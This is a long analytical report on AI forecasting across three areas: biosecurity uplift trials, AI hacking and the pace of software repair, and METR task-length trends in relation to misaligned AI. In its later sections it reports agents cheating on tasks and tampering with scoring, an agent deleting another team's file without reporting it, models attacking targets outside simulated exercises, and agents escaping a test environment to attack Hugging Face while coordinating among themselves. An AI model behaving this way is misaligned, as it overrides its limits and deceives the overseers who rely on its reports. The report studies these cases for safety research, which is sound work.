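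The forecasters also disagreed with one another by much more than the trial changed their estimates. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best were not much closer to agreement about the danger, with a middle half from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's result, so we can't attribute all of the narrowing to the trial.

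### Novices at a computer

In February 2026, the same month the Active Site results came out, Zhang and colleagues published a study that gave a very different impression of what AI does for novices. It used eight groups of difficult biology tasks that could be completed at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, worked on longer tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent.

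| Task | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Growing cells in a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored higher than the virologists, who scored 22 per cent. The two studies used several of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference between their results comes more from the tasks and conditions than from AI ability. Much of the novices' success on the computer-based tests may also have come from repeating the models' answers. On most of these tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices using AI.

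The exception among the computer tasks was a long exercise on designing a virus, in which the group without AI scored 58 per cent and the group with AI scored 53, a difference that could be due to chance. All participants had received the scientific paper on which the exercise was based, and the researchers suspect that AI's advantage lay largely in finding the right literature. They had also accidentally left a required part of the question out of the instructions, which weakens the comparison.

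The UK AI Security Institute ran a comparison that falls between the two studies. Non-experts who used AI to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible ones, compared with people who had only the internet. The institute tested some AI-written instructions in a laboratory to check that its scoring was realistic. This showed that the instructions can work, but the people who wrote them did not have to carry them out.

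### What the date would have left open

If someone in 2023 had forecast that a model would overtake most virologists on their own questions in April 2025, the forecast would have been impressive, since Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. It would also have been useful. Righetti separates when a company should start building safeguards from when they have to work reliably. Filters for dangerous biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and a company that knew the date in advance would have known when to begin. Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025 partly as a precaution, a month before Active Site's participants started work.

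But the forecaster would not have known whether novices could turn the models' answers into laboratory results or, if they couldn't, what would stop them. The best countermeasure depends on that obstacle. If novices mainly lack information, a filter on the model could reduce the risk considerably. If they lack manual skill, a filter would reduce it less and still hinder legitimate scientists. If they would struggle to get materials, checks on suppliers look more promising. Active Site's participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory already stocked with the materials, so even the trial could not test whether novices would struggle to get them.

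The date would not have shown whether a given safeguard worked, either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The researchers suggest that a misleading answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, because a person who is refused knows to look elsewhere. A company that tried this would also risk misleading honest researchers, and neither the study nor a forecast of test scores can establish whether the benefit would justify that risk.

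The forecaster would also have had to guess which users to worry about. Righetti stresses that the trial directly addressed one threat model, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Trained people already have the skills that Active Site's participants lacked, and they are better at spotting bad advice. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can do some biological design work themselves and let experts test many more designs than before. Trials with teams of experts may matter more for assessing the worst outcomes, but they would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

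### Newer models

The trial's null result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. By Righetti's count, companies released four new frontier models during the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do, and they expect novices to get better at using AI.

There is now more specific evidence that the result has dated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. People could do one part of the DNA task, choosing what to combine and by which method, entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also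 requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people had a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

The models had often given the wrong advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and had then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. They would also still have had the other core tasks to complete. But the estimate suggests that a better model could produce a larger uplift even if participants' practical skills stayed the same.

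Scientists at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that carried out this analysis with the research institute RAND, doubt that inexperience ever gave much protection against biological misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. More than half of the internet group succeeded at the cell-growing task, which fits their argument, but almost nobody finished the full sequence, which fits it less well.

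Newer tests of the models alone leave much of this unresolved. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found that models still do comparatively badly on laboratory questions that call for an expert's intuition about the best approach. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) acknowledges that it measured planning and did not directly measure whether a model improves results in the laboratory.

The laboratory trial has not been repeated. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift as something future studies could find. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying that in its internal studies novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This need not contradict the Active Site result, because some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, with and without AI. The statement gives no success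 rate for a comparison group, so readers cannot work out the uplift from it. Before the new analysis of the notebooks, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 per cent of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030.

Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks cost, but it took four people more than a year. A company would sometimes release a model before anyone had measured its uplift, then tighten the safeguards if a later trial showed the need. Righetti accepts a few months of added risk where misuse is unlikely. The plan fails for a model that people can download, because the company cannot add safeguards to copies it no longer controls.

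## AI hacking and the limits of software repair

An AI model can break into a computer network by itself, so tests of hacking ability should be a better guide to harm than the virology tests were. Models have improved at hacking faster than published trend lines implied. But the damage also depends on how quickly people repair their software, which those trend lines don't measure.

### Four trend lines

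Researchers often measure a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly uses a rate of 80 per cent. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks.

A trend line shows how many months that length takes to double. In November 2025, AISI estimated eight months. Peters (2025) had independently found about five, but all of that study's evidence on longer tasks came from competitions in which contestants break into practice systems. AISI cut its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. That spring, the research firm Lyptus tested models with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024,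 according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Trend line | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

AISI's first estimate soon proved too slow, and Peters had come closest to the revised one. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either AISI estimate implied. Going from 16 minutes to about eight hours requires five doublings, which would take 40 months at AISI's first estimated rate and nearly two years at its second. Mythos Preview appeared a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, and it solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks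 are too few for a precise measurement, and AISI lacked the longer tasks needed to find the model's limit.

AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Still, none of the four lines overestimated the pace of progress.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, whose 32 steps would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range that the first version had failed to finish.

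These were easy targets because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI spent five months preparing a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median at 15.4 hours and $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

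Zero Energy still had no active defenders, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model, or whether a security team would have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. But they show that cost would be a small obstacle for an attacker who had such a model without its safeguards.

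### More flaws and more attacks

Security researchers record software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, in a public catalogue. From the start of 2026 to 9 November, it gained 93,450 entries, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck. The French technology site Clubic, citing VulnCheck's figures, reported that the year's total passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, but the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent.

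Even if that share holds steady, the number of exploited flaws rises with the total, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 if the total reaches 100,000. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of damage, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, also warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The June warning seems to have been right about the direction,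 though the evidence took several months to appear.

The new attacks didn't depend on the ability that Zero Energy tests. As Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were combining existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made the attackers faster and more persistent and lowered their costs. Organisations that had neglected basic security were at risk from models much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra.

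### The queue for repairs

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help defenders find software flaws before attackers did. It gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic itself scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It publishes some of those findings in a ledger, which VulnCheck has followed.

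| Anthropic's figures | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. Somebody has to check that each finding is real, report it and write a repair, and then users have to install the new version. The slowest step limits how many flaws people can close. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identified the company's own checking as a bottleneck. Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

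Anthropic then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, leaving them to do much of the checking. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and examined 34. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity; the other nine awaited a verdict.

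Suppose a maintainer works 20 days a month and needs half a day to check a report and two days to repair a real flaw.

If one report in four is real, roughly the share at curl, each report takes a day on average, and the maintainer repairs five flaws a month. If a better ability to find flaws quadruples the number of reports without improving their quality, the queue gets longer but the maintainer still repairs five a month. If every report were real, the maintainer could repair eight. If only one in four were real but AI drafted the repairs and halved the time they took, the maintainer could repair between six and seven.

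The ledger probably makes the problem look worse than it is. At 15 repairs every eight weeks, maintainers would need nearly 50 years to clear the 4,866 reports, but Anthropic updates the ledger irregularly and in bulk. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired findings when the ledger had only 202. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, also has a commercial interest because it sells information about which flaws to address first.

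Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would have little basis for choosing which flaw to repair first.

Publishing a repair can temporarily add to the danger, because it reveals that a flaw existed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test on the web browser Firefox, using repairs that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, produced working attacks from such repairs for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Writing repairs faster therefore gives less protection if delivery stays slow. The credit-rating company Moody's found in October 2026 that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

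### Finding, repairing, delaying or replacing

Someone who correctly forecast in 2025 that AI would become very good at finding software flaws could have argued from this for any of four government policies: paying for more searching, paying maintainers to make repairs, pressing companies to delay releasing their models, or replacing old software. To choose among them, a government would have needed information that the forecast did not provide.

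How much it helps to delay a model's release depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that they trailed closed models in hacking by six to seven months. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. If a company holds back a model for a year and an open equivalent arrives after six months, the second half of the delay does little to stop attackers. It might still keep the better tool from defenders who don't have early access.

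Repair times determine how much defenders can do with those six months. Suppose maintainers take three months to repair a flaw and users take another three to install the new version. Defenders can then close a flaw they find on the first day just before the open model arrives, but not one they find a month later. If users took one month instead of three, defenders could close every flaw they found in the first two months. In this example, spending on faster delivery of repairs would achieve more than spending on additional searching.

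The six-month figure is uncertain. AISI cautioned that its estimate didn't show whether open models would match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Epoch AI's figure applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have caught up with it in October or November 2026. A forecast of that date would have helped Glasswing's partners by showing how long they had to finish their repairs.

Old software is a different problem, because faster repair doesn't help if nobody still writes patches for it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, attributes the danger to weaknesses that people have tolerated for too long. If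 most damage comes through unsupported software, replacing it could achieve more than finding further flaws in software that is still maintained. The number of vulnerabilities in the public catalogue doesn't show where the damage occurs, so it can't be used to decide between the two.

People also disagree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that it favours attackers for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. Horne emphasises that AI lets defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever. Both can be right, since a software company may gain from AI while a hospital running its old products falls further behind. A forecast for one sector would be more useful than a general verdict. For example, a hospital regulator might ask what share of next year's break-ins will use flaws that have had a patch for more than a month. A high share would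 favour work on installing patches faster, while a low share would strengthen the case for finding new flaws.

A filter on a commercial model might stop attackers who buy resold access, but not those who use open models. The NCSC names both routes, but forecasting the effect of safeguards also requires knowing how many attacks use each. Those numbers can't be taken from AISI's Zero Energy results, because the safeguards were off. If 70 per cent of AI-assisted attacks used open models, even a perfect filter on commercial ones could prevent at most 30 per cent, and fewer if the blocked attackers switched to open models.

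### The case for early warning

Defenders did use their early warning. In an update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government began testing frontier models in its own defences. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest level of hacking ability, so OpenAI expanded its safeguard testing.

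Much of this preparation followed tests of existing models rather than forecasts of future ones. But giving defenders a head start makes sense only if one expects attackers to get similar tools, and that expectation was a forecast, which held up well. By June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) could cite sceptics who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. The sceptics took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, but it also meant that Anthropic could not have kept the ability scarce for long by withholding its own model.

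It is harder to judge whether Glasswing prevented many attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was overstated, but a successful programme would also produce a low number, because defenders would repair the flaws before attackers could use them. A comparable set of flaws that Anthropic found and left alone would help distinguish between these explanations, but nobody has one.

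A more accurate trend line could also have helped, because software companies need months to hire reviewers and change their release schedules. A warning in November 2025 of what Mythos Preview would do in April would have given them a useful start. But they would also have had to foresee that checking and repair would fall behind. Garrity suspects that Anthropic did not foresee this. The company launched its scanning service, which lets maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves, six months after Glasswing began.

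## The task-length trend and the risk of misaligned AI

In the cases so far, the danger came from people who misused AI. An AI system can also do damage when nobody means any harm, by pursuing a task in ways that neither its developers nor its users wanted. Researchers call such a system misaligned. The damage it could do depends partly on how much work it can do before anybody checks, and the best-known forecasts of that amount extend a trend line from METR.

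### Measuring ability in hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. Like AISI's measure of hacking ability, it is a length of task counted in skilled people's time, but the model has to succeed only half the time. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

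P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so it doesn't imply an even chance on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

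In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They wrote that if the trend carried over to real software work, within five years AI would be able to automate many tasks that take a person a month.

### A faster trend

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
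| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

METR has changed its set of tasks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But if task length had doubled every seven months from o3's level, it would have reached about 12 hours by November 2026, and the actual figure was more than three times that. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, models would reach month-long tasks around mid-2027, nearly three years ahead of the original projection.

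People who knew the trend well still underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that AI's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that by March this forecast already looked much too conservative.

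The speed of the trend is better established than any single horizon. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error scaled all the horizons equally, the doubling time would stay the same.

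A company that wants reliable work also has to wait longer than the headline figure suggests. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculated that models reach an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of a given length about two doubling times after they reach 50 per cent.

### Developers at work

METR also tested how AI affected the speed of experienced open-source developers. In early 2025, 16 of them worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

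Models reached time horizons of an hour or two during these months. METR's test tasks are self-contained, have clear rules for success, and resemble work a new employee could do without knowing the project. The developers in the trial, by contrast, knew their code intimately and had to meet their projects' standards. In other work, METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it.

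The slowdown has probably disappeared. In February 2026 METR reported that developers from the original group took about 18 per cent less time with AI, although the uncertainty range included no effect. METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those may be the tasks where AI helps most.

By November METR was studying a whole company, Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the gain. Outsiders can't check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic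 in October 2026* (2026).

The gap between tests and ordinary work may still be wide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

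### Two scenarios and their grades

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has published two detailed accounts of the years ahead. His group, the AI Futures Project, released the second, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding in 2027 and within the year becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, so a development the scenario placed 12 months after its publication would take about 18 months. For example, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell short of the 85 per cent predicted for mid-2025. The estimate of overall pace depends on the method of averaging. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58 to 66 per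 cent. Individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but the graders thought these a worse guide. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the scenario's rapid advance from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

METR's developer trial lowered the grade too. In a later comment, the AI Futures Project said it had written the scenario before the trial and had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025. By late 2025, the speed-up was about what the project had assumed for the start of the year. In November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that the doubled pace at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. The February grade and Mowshowitz's judgment cover different periods and quantities, so the scenario may have predicted progress that was too fast for 2025 and too slow for 2026.

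Kokotajlo's earlier account, *What 2026 looks like*, dates from 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay by a co-author of his on the second scenario, says a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. A friendly colleague's overall impression is weaker evidence than a score for each prediction, but few people writing in 2021 came as close to what happened.

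Neither grade tests the part of *AI 2027* that worried many readers most, in which AI systems secretly work against their developers. A model able to complete week-long tasks could also carry out sabotage that takes a week, but a forecast of its time horizon doesn't estimate how likely it is to do so.

### Does ability explain cheating?

Cheating on assigned work is a mild form of misalignment that researchers can count. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, run on 20 models in 25 scenarios. Cheating covered tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large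 file that another team was using and didn't report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
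| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

More capable models seem to cheat less on this test. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), and both have low cheating rates. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. A more capable agent may have less need to cheat because it can do the task honestly.

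But the developer also appears to matter. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. These companies may both train more carefully against cheating and build the strongest models, in which case the stronger models would cheat less, but not because they are stronger. Twenty models from a handful of developers are too few to separate the two explanations, and the estimates are imprecise. The range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. A better test would be to train copies of one model in different ways and compare how often they cheat.

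Another test found the opposite pattern. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity exercises that tested whether models would attack targets outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, less capable earlier models from the same company. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what users would see. Attacking somebody else's software supply chain requires hacking skill, whereas deleting a file takes little skill. Greater ability could therefore plausibly reduce one kind of misconduct and increase another, and somebody who knew the 2026 horizon exactly would still have had to guess which kind would increase.

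There is also disagreement about how much minor misbehaviour reveals. Cawley (2026) reports the argument that *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives this some support, since models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. The AISI result is a reason not to assume that a model that rarely misbehaves on everyday tasks is safe on unusual ones.

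### The same model in different company

Teammates can change how often a model cheats without changing its ability. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see one another's submissions in a shared record. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing.

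Instructions also affect cheating, though less predictably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the average cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But adding a prohibition increased cheating in four of the models.

A real incident in July 2026 combined most of these elements. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to beat the test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages. This took considerable skill, and a horizon forecast would have given fair warning of that. To prevent the incident, OpenAI could have changed how it trained the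 models, kept the agents from communicating or secured the test environment better. Vaid's results favour keeping agents apart, or at least hiding failed attempts to cheat from the other agents, and that choice doesn't depend on how long a task the agents could complete.

Cheating also distorts the measurement of ability. In Kouremetis's exercises without a prohibition on cheating, models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but only 26.1 per cent of the time honestly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. METR has people review and rescore suspicious runs before it publishes a horizon, so even the ability trend depends on how well evaluators catch cheating.

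### An early comparison from 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran an early forecasting tournament that compared progress in AI capabilities with progress in something closer to safety. Forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four tests by June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
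| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Labelling images that an attacker has subtly altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The last test measures robustness, and it was the only one on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that abilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. But the result is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from one safety-related test over one year, and the shortfall was only four points.

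Cotra's capability forecast for 2026 has since proved too low, and the one in *AI 2027* for 2025 was too high. Forecasting AI capabilities has also become a regular exercise. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that partly tracks whether the world resembles *AI 2027*.

Different aspects of safety have improved at different rates. Google's newest models are among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of resistance to instructions hidden in documents, yet every Gemini 4 model cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Robustness to altered images would have been a poor predictor of either result. Some safety measures have improved quickly, as the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 shows. Forecasters can't yet extrapolate these trends with much confidence, because Gray Swan's tracker is new and they lack the years of comparable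 scores that METR has for capabilities.

### What the horizon can settle

Some safety work, such as building tests, does depend on the length of task a model can complete. METR's old set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In April 2025, o3's horizon was 110 minutes. From there, horizons would have reached the 16-hour limit in February 2027 if they doubled every seven months, and in May 2026 if they doubled every four. METR posted a warning about the limit on 8 May 2026. Long tasks are slow to prepare because people have to attempt them too. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 had measured human times. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. Anyone who trusted the faster trend in 2025 had a good reason to start building harder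 tasks at once. Choosing research projects by expected dates rests on similar reasoning.

The trend can also help a company estimate when people will no longer be able to check AI's work. Suppose the longest tasks AI can do now would take a person 40 hours, and checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, so each of these tasks needs four hours of review. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the longest tasks in a year will take a person about 400 hours, and each will need a full 40-hour week of review. If it doubles every seven months, they will take about 130 hours and need 13 hours of review.

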